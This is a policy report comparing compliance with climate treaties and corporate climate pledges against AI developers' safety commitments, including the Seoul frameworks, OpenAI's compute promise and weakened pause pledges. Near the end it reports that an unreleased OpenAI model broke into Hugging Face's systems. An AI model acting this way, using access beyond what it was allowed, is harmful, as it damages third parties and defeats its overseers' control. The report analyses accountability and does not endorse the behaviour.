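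Respondents found pledges more credible when they seemed bold given a country's circumstances. The result reversed when the researchers measured ambition against other scientists' calculations of how much each country would need to cut for the world to stay within 1.5°C. The closer a pledge came to that standard, the less respondents expected the country to keep it.

The first result may also reflect people's opinions of their governments rather than anything about the pledges. The same person rated both ambition and credibility, so someone who thinks well of their government may give it high marks on both, and a critic may give it low marks on both. The two ratings would then rise and fall together even if bold pledges were no more reliable. Negotiators were more optimistic than scientists about their own countries, which fits this explanation, though they may also have known more. Loyalty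 is less likely to explain Europe's high scores, because experts from other regions also rated its pledge as both ambitious and credible.

The quality of a country's government predicted credibility in every version of the analysis, but its income from fossil fuels and expected damage from climate change did not. Among countries with equally good governments, richer ones looked less credible. The researchers therefore thought that whether a country keeps a climate pledge depends mainly on its domestic institutions. That may be right on average, but capable institutions can also carry out a policy reversal. Climate Action Tracker now lists Canada and New Zealand, both with well-run governments, among the countries reversing their climate policies.

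Expert judgement cannot show whether countries will keep their pledges, much less whether the pledges changed what they did. The survey's answers about motives are a reason for caution on the second point. Among respondents outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the most common reasons for expecting their country to keep its pledge were that doing so would help economic growth or reduce local pollution. Governments would have had both reasons without a treaty.

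### An experiment with fines and peer evaluation

In a laboratory, unlike in history, researchers can give similar groups different rules and compare the results. For *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (2025), Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim recruited 371 people through the National University of Singapore and put them in groups of three. In each of 18 rounds, every player chose how much to produce, from 0 to 40 units. Each unit earned 12 points, but total production also raised the chance of a disaster, which would wipe out a player's earnings for that round. That chance was total production divided by 100 and then squared, so a group that produced 60 units faced a 36 per cent risk (0.6²).

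The group does best if each player produces 19.2 units, which gives each an expected 154 points. But if two players stop at 19.2, the third can raise production to about 33 and expect about 194 points, while the other two can expect only about 111 each. If all three consider only their own earnings, each produces 25.8 units and expects 124 points. This is the same dilemma as in the earlier two-party example, except that players choose how much to produce instead of choosing yes or no.

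After three rounds without an agreement, some groups began to make pledges. Players in these groups proposed their own limits for the next three rounds and voted on the whole set, and each then decided whether to join. In some of these groups, a player who joined and exceeded the limit paid an automatic fine of 8 points a unit, a rule modelled on Kyoto. The experimenters shared the fines equally among those who had joined.

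They had set the fine just high enough that, if everyone had joined and pledged 19.2 units, nobody would have gained by producing more. When everyone produces 19.2 units, one more unit earns the player who makes it 5.33 points. The fine for that unit is 8 points, but a third of it comes back to the offender as their share, so the offender loses a net 5.33 points.

Players also rated one another in half of the groups, both those with pledges and those without. Each round, a player could give up to three reputation points to one member at the other's expense, and the member with the most points at the end had a tree planted in their name.

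| Rules | Players who joined | Pledges below the player's earlier production | Pledges kept | Average production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledges | – | – | – | 23.5 |
| Peer evaluation only | – | – | – | 23.2 |
| Pledges only | 85% | 33% | 90% | 23.6 |
| Pledges and peer evaluation | 89% | 16% | 94% | 23.5 |
| Pledges and fines | 80% | 19% | 98% | 24.0 |
| Pledges, fines and peer evaluation | 67% | 13% | 96% | 23.6 |

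Neither fines nor peer evaluation, alone or together, reduced production. Fines made players keep their pledges more often, but compliance was already high without them, and players could avoid the fines by promising little or by staying out. Participation was lowest when groups had both fines and peer evaluation, and pledges were most ambitious when they had neither. These differences in participation and ambition could be due to chance, because they are no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

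Peer evaluation failed because players who lost points for producing more did not then cut back. Players also gave no credit for ambitious pledges. In groups without fines, players with undemanding pledges earned more points, perhaps because those pledges were easier to keep.

Anonymous players who earned about eight US dollars in half an hour differ greatly from governments, which negotiate face to face and have lasting reputations. The fine was also much tougher than Kyoto's actual penalty, which a country could postpone or escape. This strengthens the result, because even a fine that nobody could postpone did not help when players chose their own limits. Del Ponte and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, high enough penalties did raise contributions when everyone had to take part. The problem seems to be that players chose both whether to join and what their targets were, and Paris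 leaves both choices to governments.

### Why the two compliance records are hard to compare

All 36 countries that took full part in Kyoto's first period complied, while fewer than half of the G20 countries that UNEP assessed are likely to meet their Paris pledges for 2030. The two records differ in several ways besides whether the targets were binding, and those differences also affect the result, so this comparison alone is not enough to conclude that binding targets work better.

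| | Kyoto, 2008–2012 | Paris, pledges for 2030 | Which record looks better as a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries counted | Industrialised countries that stayed in | Large emitters, rich and poor | Kyoto |
| Basis for the result | Final accounts, after countries had bought missing units | Projections from current policies | Probably Kyoto |
| Economic conditions | A deep recession in most members | A pandemic, then recovery | Probably Kyoto |
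| Cost of clean energy | High | Much lower | Paris |
| Depth of targets | Very uneven | Very uneven | Unclear |

Kyoto's perfect score leaves out the United States and Canada. Had both stayed in and missed their targets, the score would have been 36 out of 38. That is still high, but the 36 would include Russia and Ukraine, whose targets required nothing of them.

Timing may matter even more. Japan complied with Kyoto by using the market mechanisms, but a projection from its policies three years before the first period began might well have classed it as off track. Some countries that now look likely to miss their Paris pledges may also catch up by 2030, while others may fall further behind as the governments that wrote the pledges lose elections.

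Other things being equal, cheaper clean energy should make Paris pledges easier to keep than Kyoto's targets were. A government that closed a coal plant in 2008 usually had to replace it with something more expensive, whereas in 2026 solar or wind power may well cost less. The fact that so many countries are still off track therefore counts against Paris, unless their pledges are also deeper than Kyoto's targets, and there is no agreed way to test that.

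### The trade between depth, participation and compliance

The comparison is consistent with a trade-off between how much each country promises, how many countries take part and how many keep their promises, but it does not show which treaty worked better. Suppose ten countries have equal emissions. Under one treaty, three promise to cut 20 tonnes each beyond what they would have done anyway, and all three deliver. Under another, all ten promise to cut an extra 10 tonnes each, but six deliver and four make no extra cuts. Each treaty saves 60 tonnes, although compliance is 100 per cent under the first and 60 per cent under the second.

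Kyoto's second period shows part of this trade-off between ambition and participation, since several countries declined its deeper targets. Paris kept almost every country in by letting each decide how much to promise, and many promised little. The experiment's results are consistent with this trade-off, though only the effect on compliance is statistically significant.

This can be true even though respondents to the expert survey saw ambition and credibility go together. Suppose one country is willing to cut 30 tonnes and promises 25, while another is willing to cut 5 and promises 10. The first country's pledge is both more ambitious and more credible. But if that country promised 35, it would probably break its pledge too. Comparing countries shows which are willing to do more, but it can hide what happens when one of them promises more than it is willing to deliver.

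Supporters of Paris think it handled this trade sensibly. The political scientist Robert Keohane and the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer argued soon after its adoption that pledge and review offered a way out of the deadlock over binding targets, although they expected the results to depend on politics within each country. The researchers who ran the expert survey are more confident. They think a government that is unsure what a policy will cost can promise more when it risks no penalty, and that regular review can then put pressure on it to go further.

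Sceptics reply that a promise without a penalty does not reduce the temptation to free-ride. This follows from Barrett's criticism of Kyoto's weak penalty, and it applies more strongly to Paris, which has none. Del Ponte and colleagues argue that voluntary agreements shift the problem rather than solve it, because a country that would once have broken a demanding promise can now make an easy one and keep it.

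The sceptics better explain why the pledges were shallow and why progress stalled for five years. They have more trouble showing that binding targets would have achieved more, because governments can refuse those too, as Japan and Russia did after Kyoto's first period.

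## How far evidence about states applies to companies

AI developers are companies, and many companies have made climate pledges too. Most of the roughly 1,000 firms with emission targets for 2020 reported meeting them, but nearly a third stopped reporting on their targets before the results were due. Evaluations of voluntary industry programmes have mostly found small effects or none. Companies, like states, tend to make promises that are easy to keep. But companies can drop a promise more quietly than states can, and governments can force them to act in a way that nobody can force a state to.

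### Corporate emission targets for 2020

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) tracks 1,041 companies that had promised to reduce their emissions by 2020 and had reported their targets to CDP, which collects climate data from businesses. On average, they had promised a cut of about 24 per cent.

| Outcome | Companies | Share | Companies that issued a press release on the outcome | Companies whose outcome the media covered |
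|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 60.8% | 12 | 48 |
| Missed it | 88 | 8.5% | 0 | 3 |
| Stopped reporting on it | 320 | 30.7% | 0 | 0 |

The 320 companies in the last row kept filing reports with CDP but left the target out. Finland's national airline, Finnair, also had a target for 2020, but when that year came, its financial statements did not mention it, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The airline had set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

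Some companies had replaced the old target with a more ambitious one, so not every disappearance meant a failure. But the researchers could use reported emissions to work out the result for companies that had promised a cut in total tonnes, and 63 per cent of these would have missed. If the same share applied to all 320 companies whose targets disappeared, the total number that missed would be about 290 rather than 88. The success rate would then be about 72 per cent, compared with 88 per cent among the companies that reported a result. The pandemic does not explain most of the disappearances, because only 15 per cent of them happened in 2020.

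The media covered only three of the misses, and in each case the company had already admitted the failure in its own sustainability report. Of the 78 such reports that the researchers found from companies that missed their targets, only 26 acknowledged the failure. Share prices did not react significantly to the misses. Environmental ratings, media sentiment and the number of environmental proposals from shareholders did not change significantly either, compared with companies that had met their targets. Yet ratings and media sentiment had improved when companies first announced the targets.

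FedEx and Kraft Heinz are possible exceptions. Over roughly two weeks of trading after headlines about their missed targets, FedEx's shares fell by about 4 per cent and Kraft Heinz's by about 6 per cent, relative to what the researchers would have expected. Both companies then faced environmental proposals from shareholders. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that investors may react when they know about a missed target, and that a company that admits a failure may suffer more than one that hides it.

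Disclosure laws did not obviously help. In countries that required companies to disclose environmental information, 34 per cent of companies stopped reporting on their targets, compared with 22 per cent elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a company under more pressure may do itself less harm by dropping a target than by missing it. They add that reported successes may be less reliable where no such law applies.

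Under Kyoto, a country could not remove a target this way while it stayed in the protocol, because outside experts checked its emissions every year. Part of the gap between Kyoto's perfect compliance and the companies' mixed record may come from differences in the targets themselves, but under Kyoto it was at least possible to tell whether a country had met its target.

Some AI developers have softened their climate pledges because of AI. Six years ago Google was confident that by 2030 it would run entirely on clean electricity and remove as much pollution as it produced. It now calls those goals a "moonshot" (Fortune, 2026). Microsoft still aims to remove more carbon than it creates by 2030, but describes the effort as "a marathon, not a sprint". Google had already dropped its older promise of carbon neutrality after AI drove up its emissions (Roytburg, 2024). Both companies may still reach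 their 2030 goals. But the race to build AI has put pressure on pledges that only raise its cost, and a safety pledge that delays a model would interfere with that race more directly.

### The closure of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Banks made a joint pledge through the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which began in 2021 under the UN Environment Programme. Members promised to align their lending and investment with net zero emissions by 2050. Each had 18 months after joining to set interim targets for 2030 or sooner. The alliance had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

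In March 2024 the alliance's members voted to tighten their rules so that targets would also cover banks' work in issuing shares and bonds for clients, according to UNEP FI (2024), the UN body that hosted the alliance. Goldman Sachs left that December, and the five other largest American banks had followed by 20 January (Insurance Journal, 2025). Canadian and Japanese banks left next. Some American lawmakers had alleged that membership broke antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors.

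The remaining members of the Net Zero Banking Alliance loosened its rules in April 2025. The old rules said that banks "shall" set targets, while the new ones only "recommended" it, according to Global Trade Review's *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals*. The members also changed the temperature goal from 1.5°C to well below 2°C. According to ABN AMRO's *NZBA loosens climate ambitions*, banks no longer had to explain why they ignored the guidelines or name a year for phasing out coal. The alliance's chair hoped that the change would attract more banks. The Dutch bank Triodos left on the day of the announcement and called the new rules "watered down".

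Barclays left in August, saying that most global banks had already left. Later that month the alliance paused its work and asked members whether it should stop having members and keep only its guidance. They agreed, and it closed on 3 October 2025.

Weaker rules did not keep more members in, although the trade-off between depth and participation suggests they should have. This may be because the American critics objected to membership itself, so weaker rules could only partly satisfy them. Barclays' explanation fits the earlier two-party example, in which each party holds back only as long as the other does.

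All the banks that left the alliance except Wells Fargo appeared to be keeping their own net zero pledges, according to Trellis, a news site on sustainable business. But those pledges may have become vaguer. The Transition Pathway Initiative (2025), which assesses companies' climate plans, reviewed 36 banks and found that banks had replaced some firm language on net zero with less precise wording.

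It is also doubtful that membership had changed much. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) uses the European Central Bank's loan records to show that, relative to their other lending, members did not cut lending to the sectors they had targeted any more than banks outside the alliance did. The data rule out a difference above 2.6 per cent. Members' borrowers were also no more likely to set climate targets or reduce their emissions. The members' environmental and social ratings, however, rose substantially after they joined. The loan records cover only banks based in the euro area and only the alliance's first few years, but on this evidence its closure probably did the climate little harm.

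### Older evaluations of voluntary programmes

In the 1980s an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public opinion turned against the whole chemical industry. The American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt. The code listed more than 100 management practices but set no emissions limits. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, much as AI developers do under their safety frameworks. In the programme's first decade, the association expelled no members for falling short.

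In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox could evaluate Responsible Care because American law already required plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared emissions from each of 3,606 plants with the level predicted by the plant's size and type of production. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996, but Responsible Care members improved more slowly than other companies. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but they still found no sign that membership helped.

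These evaluations have the same selection problem as the Kyoto studies. Resources for the Future's *The Performance of Voluntary Climate Programs* suggests that companies with the easiest cuts to make are more likely to join, which would make a programme look more effective than it is. The bias may have run the other way in Responsible Care, where King and Lenox found that companies that polluted more than others in their industry were more likely to join. Those companies may have wanted help, or protection from critics.

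Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this problem much as Aichele and Felbermayr did for Kyoto. Their working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of political pressure over a plant in New Jersey, which might make Dow Chemical more likely to join but would not directly change pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. With this adjustment, they estimated that plants whose owners had joined released about 16 per cent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants.

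Responsible Care made certification by outside auditors compulsory from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants and found that certification had no discernible effect on their emissions. The auditors may have had little to enforce, since the original codes set no emission levels. This finding is a warning for AI agreements that rely on auditors, but only if their standards are equally loose.

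The US government also ran voluntary climate programmes. Under Climate Wise, companies pledged specific actions and received technical advice, while the 1605(b) programme simply recorded the cuts they reported. *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US* (Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih, 2007) used confidential census data to match plants in each programme with similar plants outside it, because participants were much larger than the average plant. Matching cannot correct for factors the census does not record, such as a manager's existing plan to replace an old boiler.

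Pizer, Morgenstern and Shih (2011), in the final version of *The performance of industrial sector voluntary climate programs*, put the effect on energy spending at no more than 10 per cent and probably under 5. Plants in 1605(b), a reporting programme, spent 4 to 8 per cent less on electricity for at least three years. Those in Climate Wise, a pledge programme, spent slightly more at first, but the difference disappeared after two years. Reporting may have worked a little better than pledging, though different kinds of company may have joined each programme.

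A programme called 33/50, which targeted toxic chemicals, looked more successful. Morgenstern and colleagues describe two studies that found it reduced releases. However, a later study left out two chemicals that the law was already phasing out, and the result for the chemical industry reversed. Companies can easily seem to have kept a voluntary promise when they were obeying a law.

### How an AI developer differs from a state

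Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, which should make it easier for them to restrain one another. Six companies signed the White House accord, while the Paris Agreement has nearly 200 members. King and Lenox, following the economist Mancur Olson, note that in a small group one or two members may value the shared benefit enough to contribute more than their share. But each departure also matters more in a small group. Antitrust rules also often limit how far a trade association of competing companies can punish its members, an obstacle that states do not face.

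The pace of AI probably makes specific promises harder to keep. By the time a company has to act on a promise, its models and competitors may differ from those it expected. Kyoto's first period began more than ten years after governments agreed the targets, whereas Anthropic has revised its safety framework several times a year. But faster change also gives a company more reason to consider the later consequences of breaking a promise, because rivals may respond within months.

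Outsiders can measure a developer's conduct less easily than a country's emissions, and this also makes broken promises more likely. They can estimate a country's carbon dioxide emissions from records of the fuel it burns, but AI developers hold most of the information needed to judge their conduct. King and Lenox studied the chemical industry, whose pollution was among the best measured in the United States, and warned that a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

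Other people bear much of the harm that companies and states cause. But a government answers to citizens who suffer from a changing climate, while a company's owners can lose no more than the company is worth. This limit weakens the owners' restraint most when the possible damage is greatest. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, which is an expected damage of $1 billion. If the company is worth $100 billion, its owners' expected loss is at most $100 million, so a release that would earn them $200 million looks profitable to them.

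A smaller accident could still hurt the whole industry, as the Bhopal disaster hurt the chemical industry, and companies that share a reputation have a reason to police one another's conduct. King and Lenox point out that companies can also protect their shared reputation by improving the industry's image without reducing the danger.

The reward for being first discourages restraint more strongly in AI than in climate policy. A country that delays its emission cuts saves money but does not usually gain a lasting lead over its neighbours. An AI developer may believe that it would lose the market if it delayed by a few months. The American nuclear industry's safety institute, which King and Lenox cite as a rare success, had an easier task because regulation had reduced competition between the companies that ran the plants.

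Investors and staff can put pressure on companies in ways that have no close equivalent for states. The evidence on investors is discouraging, since share prices did not move significantly when companies missed emission targets or when the targets disappeared. Staff could matter more in AI, where developers compete for a small number of researchers, and Amodei argues that responsible conduct attracts them. None of the corporate climate studies tested the effect of staff pressure, so its size is unknown.

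The greatest difference is that a company must obey the law wherever it does business, whereas a country can refuse a treaty target. Even the threat of a law may help. The nuclear safety institute could pass its findings to a federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Researchers who found no effect from a voluntary programme for electric utilities suspected that it lacked such a threat. But governments can also push companies to abandon their pledges. American politicians, for example, pressed the banks to leave their climate alliance.

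### Which conclusions carry over

| Finding from the treaties | Evidence from companies | For AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| A good compliance record may reflect easy promises | Responsible Care members set their own targets and improved no faster than other companies | Carries over |
| Parties can leave when commitments become costly | The six largest American banks left their alliance within about two months | Carries over |
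| Outsiders can see who missed a target | Nearly a third of companies stopped reporting on theirs | Reverses for most promises |
| A party can escape a penalty by refusing to take part | Governments can bind companies that never volunteered | Reverses where a law applies |
| Concern for reputation may keep a party to its word | Investors rarely reacted to missed targets, and nobody tested the effect of staff | Undecided |
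| Experts find bolder pledges more credible | Ambitious targets were no more likely to fail, but many results are missing | Undecided |

The corporate evidence strengthens the two conclusions that carry over from states to companies, because it comes from different promises and, for Responsible Care, includes a comparison with companies that made no such promise. It also makes good compliance figures for AI pledges harder to trust than Kyoto's, because a developer may decide which results to publish.

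The effect of reputation is harder to judge. Developers may have more to lose from a broken safety pledge than FedEx had from a missed climate target, because many people who buy an AI system care whether it is safe to use, while few customers choose a parcel service for its emission targets. This reasoning applies best to failures that customers would notice, such as unreliable answers or leaked data. A pledge about biological weapons mainly protects people who are not customers, and a company could break it for years without any customer noticing.

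## Which AI safety pledges were kept and which were not

AI developers have a fairly good record of publishing what they promised, although some documents came late and eight of the twenty companies that promised a safety framework had none at the end of 2025. Outsiders can rarely check whether developers kept more expensive promises, such as protecting a model from theft. By mid-2026, four leading developers had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause work on dangerous models, but one of them, OpenAI, halted part of its training that August.

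### How to classify the outcomes

| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Kept | The developer did what it promised, by any date it had set |
| Kept late | It did what it promised, but after that date |
| Narrowed, then kept | It changed the promise to require less, then met the new version |
| Withdrawn openly | It announced that the promise no longer applied |
| Breached | The promise applied and the developer did not do what it had said |
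| Impossible to tell | Public evidence does not settle whether the promise applied or whether the developer met it |

Narrowed promises need their own category because developers write their own terms and can change them. Suppose a company promises in January to have outsiders test every model, limits the promise in May to *major* models, and releases a minor model untested in June. The release breaks the January promise but not the May one. Counting the promise as kept would reward the company for narrowing it, while counting it as broken would treat every revision as bad faith.

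### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight promises to the Biden administration about safety, security and openness. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended the promises to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. The White House did not set up a way to check whether the companies kept their promises.

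In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered each one for all sixteen companies. A company got a yes only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the question described, so press reports and leaks did not count.

| Promise | Questions | Example of what a question covered |
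|---|---|---|
| Test models by trying to make them misbehave | 3 | Whether outsiders took part |
| Share information about risks | 4 | Whether the company shared it with governments |
| Protect model weights | 3 | Whether it had a programme to detect insider threats |
| Reward outsiders who find flaws | 2 | Whether its rewards covered AI systems |
| Help people recognise AI-generated content | 4 | Whether it marked images |
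| Report publicly on models | 7 | Whether it reported their limitations |
| Study risks to society | 4 | Whether it took steps to protect children |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | Whether it supported education and training |

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI did best with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 questions, and Apple did worst with 13 per cent, or four. The six highest scores went to members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading developers set up to work on safety. Membership may not explain their high scores, since they are also some of the largest developers and have more staff to write reports.

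Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) together earned eight of a possible fifteen points.

These scores measure what companies disclose more than what they do. A company that protects its weights very well but publishes nothing about it scores 0 out of 3, while one that describes fairly ordinary precautions could score 3. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a company may have good security reasons for not publishing. In most cases, companies had not promised to publish the evidence. A score of 53 per cent therefore does not mean that companies broke 47 per cent of their promises, because for most of the missing points it is impossible to tell whether the promise was kept.

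Some promises were also a poor fit for some signatories. The original text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. Several of the sixteen companies mostly used models that others had built, so a score of zero for securing model weights means little for any company that had few weights worth stealing.

A high score does not prove that the pledges were effective, because the study has no baseline for what the companies would have done without them. Most large technology firms had privacy teams and education programmes before 2023 and could earn points for continuing them. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, partly to show whether they have changed anything.

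### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are easier to grade because the signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by a fixed deadline, which ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives as 10 February 2025.

Sixteen companies signed at first, and four joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published frameworks as of December 2025. That list compares with the signatories as follows.

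| | Had published a framework | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| First sixteen signatories | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |
| Four later signatories | Magic, Nvidia | MiniMax, 01.AI |

The eight missing companies include all three Chinese signatories, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also notes. Two of the eight, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Mistral, still had no framework in mid-2026. All eight broke the pledge, though some of the breaches probably matter little. Inflection, for example, had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed and was no longer trying to build the most advanced models.

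xAI published only a draft by the deadline and said that a final version would follow within three months. It took six. By then the European Union had made such frameworks compulsory for leading developers, so xAI may have been obeying a law as much as keeping a promise.

The deadline does seem to have mattered for several other companies. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that companies announced more than half of the twelve frameworks that year. Without the summit, it would be hard to explain why rivals with different products and lawyers all finished at about the same time. They might have written frameworks eventually, but the pledge probably made them do it sooner. There is even less evidence that most other AI pledges had an effect.

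Besides publishing documents, the signatories had promised to explain how they chose their thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable risk, and describe outsiders' part in judging the risks. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported nine days after the deadline that most of the sixteen had failed to meet at least one component of the pledge. It listed Meta and xAI among them, although both had published something. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counts both among the twelve companies that fulfilled the promise to publish. The two assessments are compatible because that count covers only whether a company published a document, while the Midas Project judged the contents.

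The signatories' most demanding promise was not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. No signatory has announced that it could not do this for one of its models. Safeguards may always have been good enough, or companies may be reluctant to conclude that they were not. A definition in AGORA's copy of the text might have let outsiders detect such reluctance, since it says "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". But it doesn't specify who should be able to assess this, and in practice the company does.

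### A late report, a share of computing power and a narrower standard

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It had promised in 2023 to report on the capabilities, limitations and safety testing of significant new models, and in Seoul to be open about how it was managing their risks. A short report appeared about three weeks later, on 16 April. Google said that the March release was experimental and that documentation would come with general availability, which did not happen until June, so by its account the report was early. Sixty British parliamentarians disagreed, and in an open letter that August they accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitment.

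"Kept late" seems the fairest description. A safety report is meant to let people judge a model before they rely on it, and the public used this one despite its "experimental" label. The delay was short, though. A report costs little compared with the model it describes, and Google could easily have avoided the dispute by publishing on the day of release or by defining in advance what counted as a release.

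OpenAI made a much more expensive promise in July 2023, when it said it would dedicate 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far, over the next four years, to working out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It set up a team called Superalignment to lead the work. Ten months later both of the team's leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

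The testimony about the first year points towards a breach, but the outcome is impossible to tell, partly because of how the promise was worded. It runs until July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory have saved most of the computing power for the end. The promised amount is also 20 per cent of what the company had in 2023, not of what it has now. If its computing power has doubled three times since then, that amount is only 2.5 per cent of the present total. OpenAI could perhaps reach that by counting safety work done by other teams, and it has never published an account that would show whether it kept the promise.

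In its policy, Anthropic promised to apply a package of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) if a model could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. On 22 May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with those safeguards in place. It had not established that the model was this dangerous, but it could no longer rule that out, and a buffer below a threshold is meant to trigger safeguards in that situation.

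Eight days earlier, however, Anthropic had narrowed the security half of the package. The standard no longer required protecting the model's weights from theft by employees who had, or could get, access to the systems that process them. The change made little difference if Anthropic could have met the older standard. If it could not, the change spared it from having to delay a major product or violate its own policy. The timing makes it more plausible that Anthropic could not meet the older standard than if the change had come a year earlier, but does not prove it.

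Anthropic took on real burdens that no law required at the time, including filters that check conversations for weapons advice. It also narrowed its pledge shortly before having to meet it. Calling the pledge "narrowed, then kept" covers both facts, while counting it as simply kept or broken would leave one out.

### Pledges to pause

The most ambitious promises were to stop developing or releasing a model that became too dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own as they approached their red lines, and that some cited what competitors do. Anthropic withdrew its pledge the most explicitly, in the February 2026 rewrite of its safety framework. At least one of the index's reviewers wrote that such changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

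For the index, a panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | No |
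| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The institute is not neutral, because it campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several panel members share its concerns. Two indicators reward companies for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that it organised. The four companies that ignored the survey ranked in the bottom four. They may well be the least careful, but the panel had less information about them. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights, even though publishing them lets customers add whatever safety controls they need.

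These objections apply more to the grades than to the finding about pause pledges, which anyone can check by comparing old and new versions of the same documents. But the four companies' changes differed, and "weakened or voided" covers everything from an added condition to a deletion. The changes are also not breaches, because a company that drops a pledge before it applies has broken no promise, just as Japan broke none by declining a second Kyoto target.

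The index also records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military applications of their models, but gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. As with the pause pledges, the companies rewrote their rules and then acted under the new ones.

### OpenAI's partial halt in August 2026

A month after the index came out, OpenAI had to decide what its own pause pledge required. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a level called "Critical" for the most dangerous capabilities. At that level, the company said it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard (quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …*, 2026).

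That summer, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. In July, after the attack, some experts asked whether OpenAI had crossed a limit it had set for itself. Later that summer, OpenAI found early evidence that a different unreleased model, Astra, might have Critical hacking abilities.

OpenAI's own account, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), appeared on 18 August. It describes a slowdown with several parts:

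- OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
- Its largest planned run of this kind remained on hold while the company trained smaller models and tested its safeguards.
- Many other tasks involving Astra stopped until staff could move them to more secure systems, but some training and testing of Astra continued.
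- New monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it covered.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk. OpenAI itself said only that Astra "may meet" the threshold, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) likewise reported that the company could not rule it out. Whether OpenAI kept its pledge depends on which account is right. If Astra had reached the Critical level, the pledge called for a halt in development, and OpenAI carried out only a partial one. If OpenAI merely could not rule that out, the pledge did not strictly apply, and OpenAI did more than it had promised.

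The policy is also ambiguous about what would end a halt. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, takes it to mean that OpenAI must put the safeguards in place before development continues. The quoted sentence requires only that the company has *specified* them, which it could do quickly. On Calvin's reading, the halt would also last for the time it takes to build the safeguards, and that delay is most of what a company racing its competitors would lose by halting.

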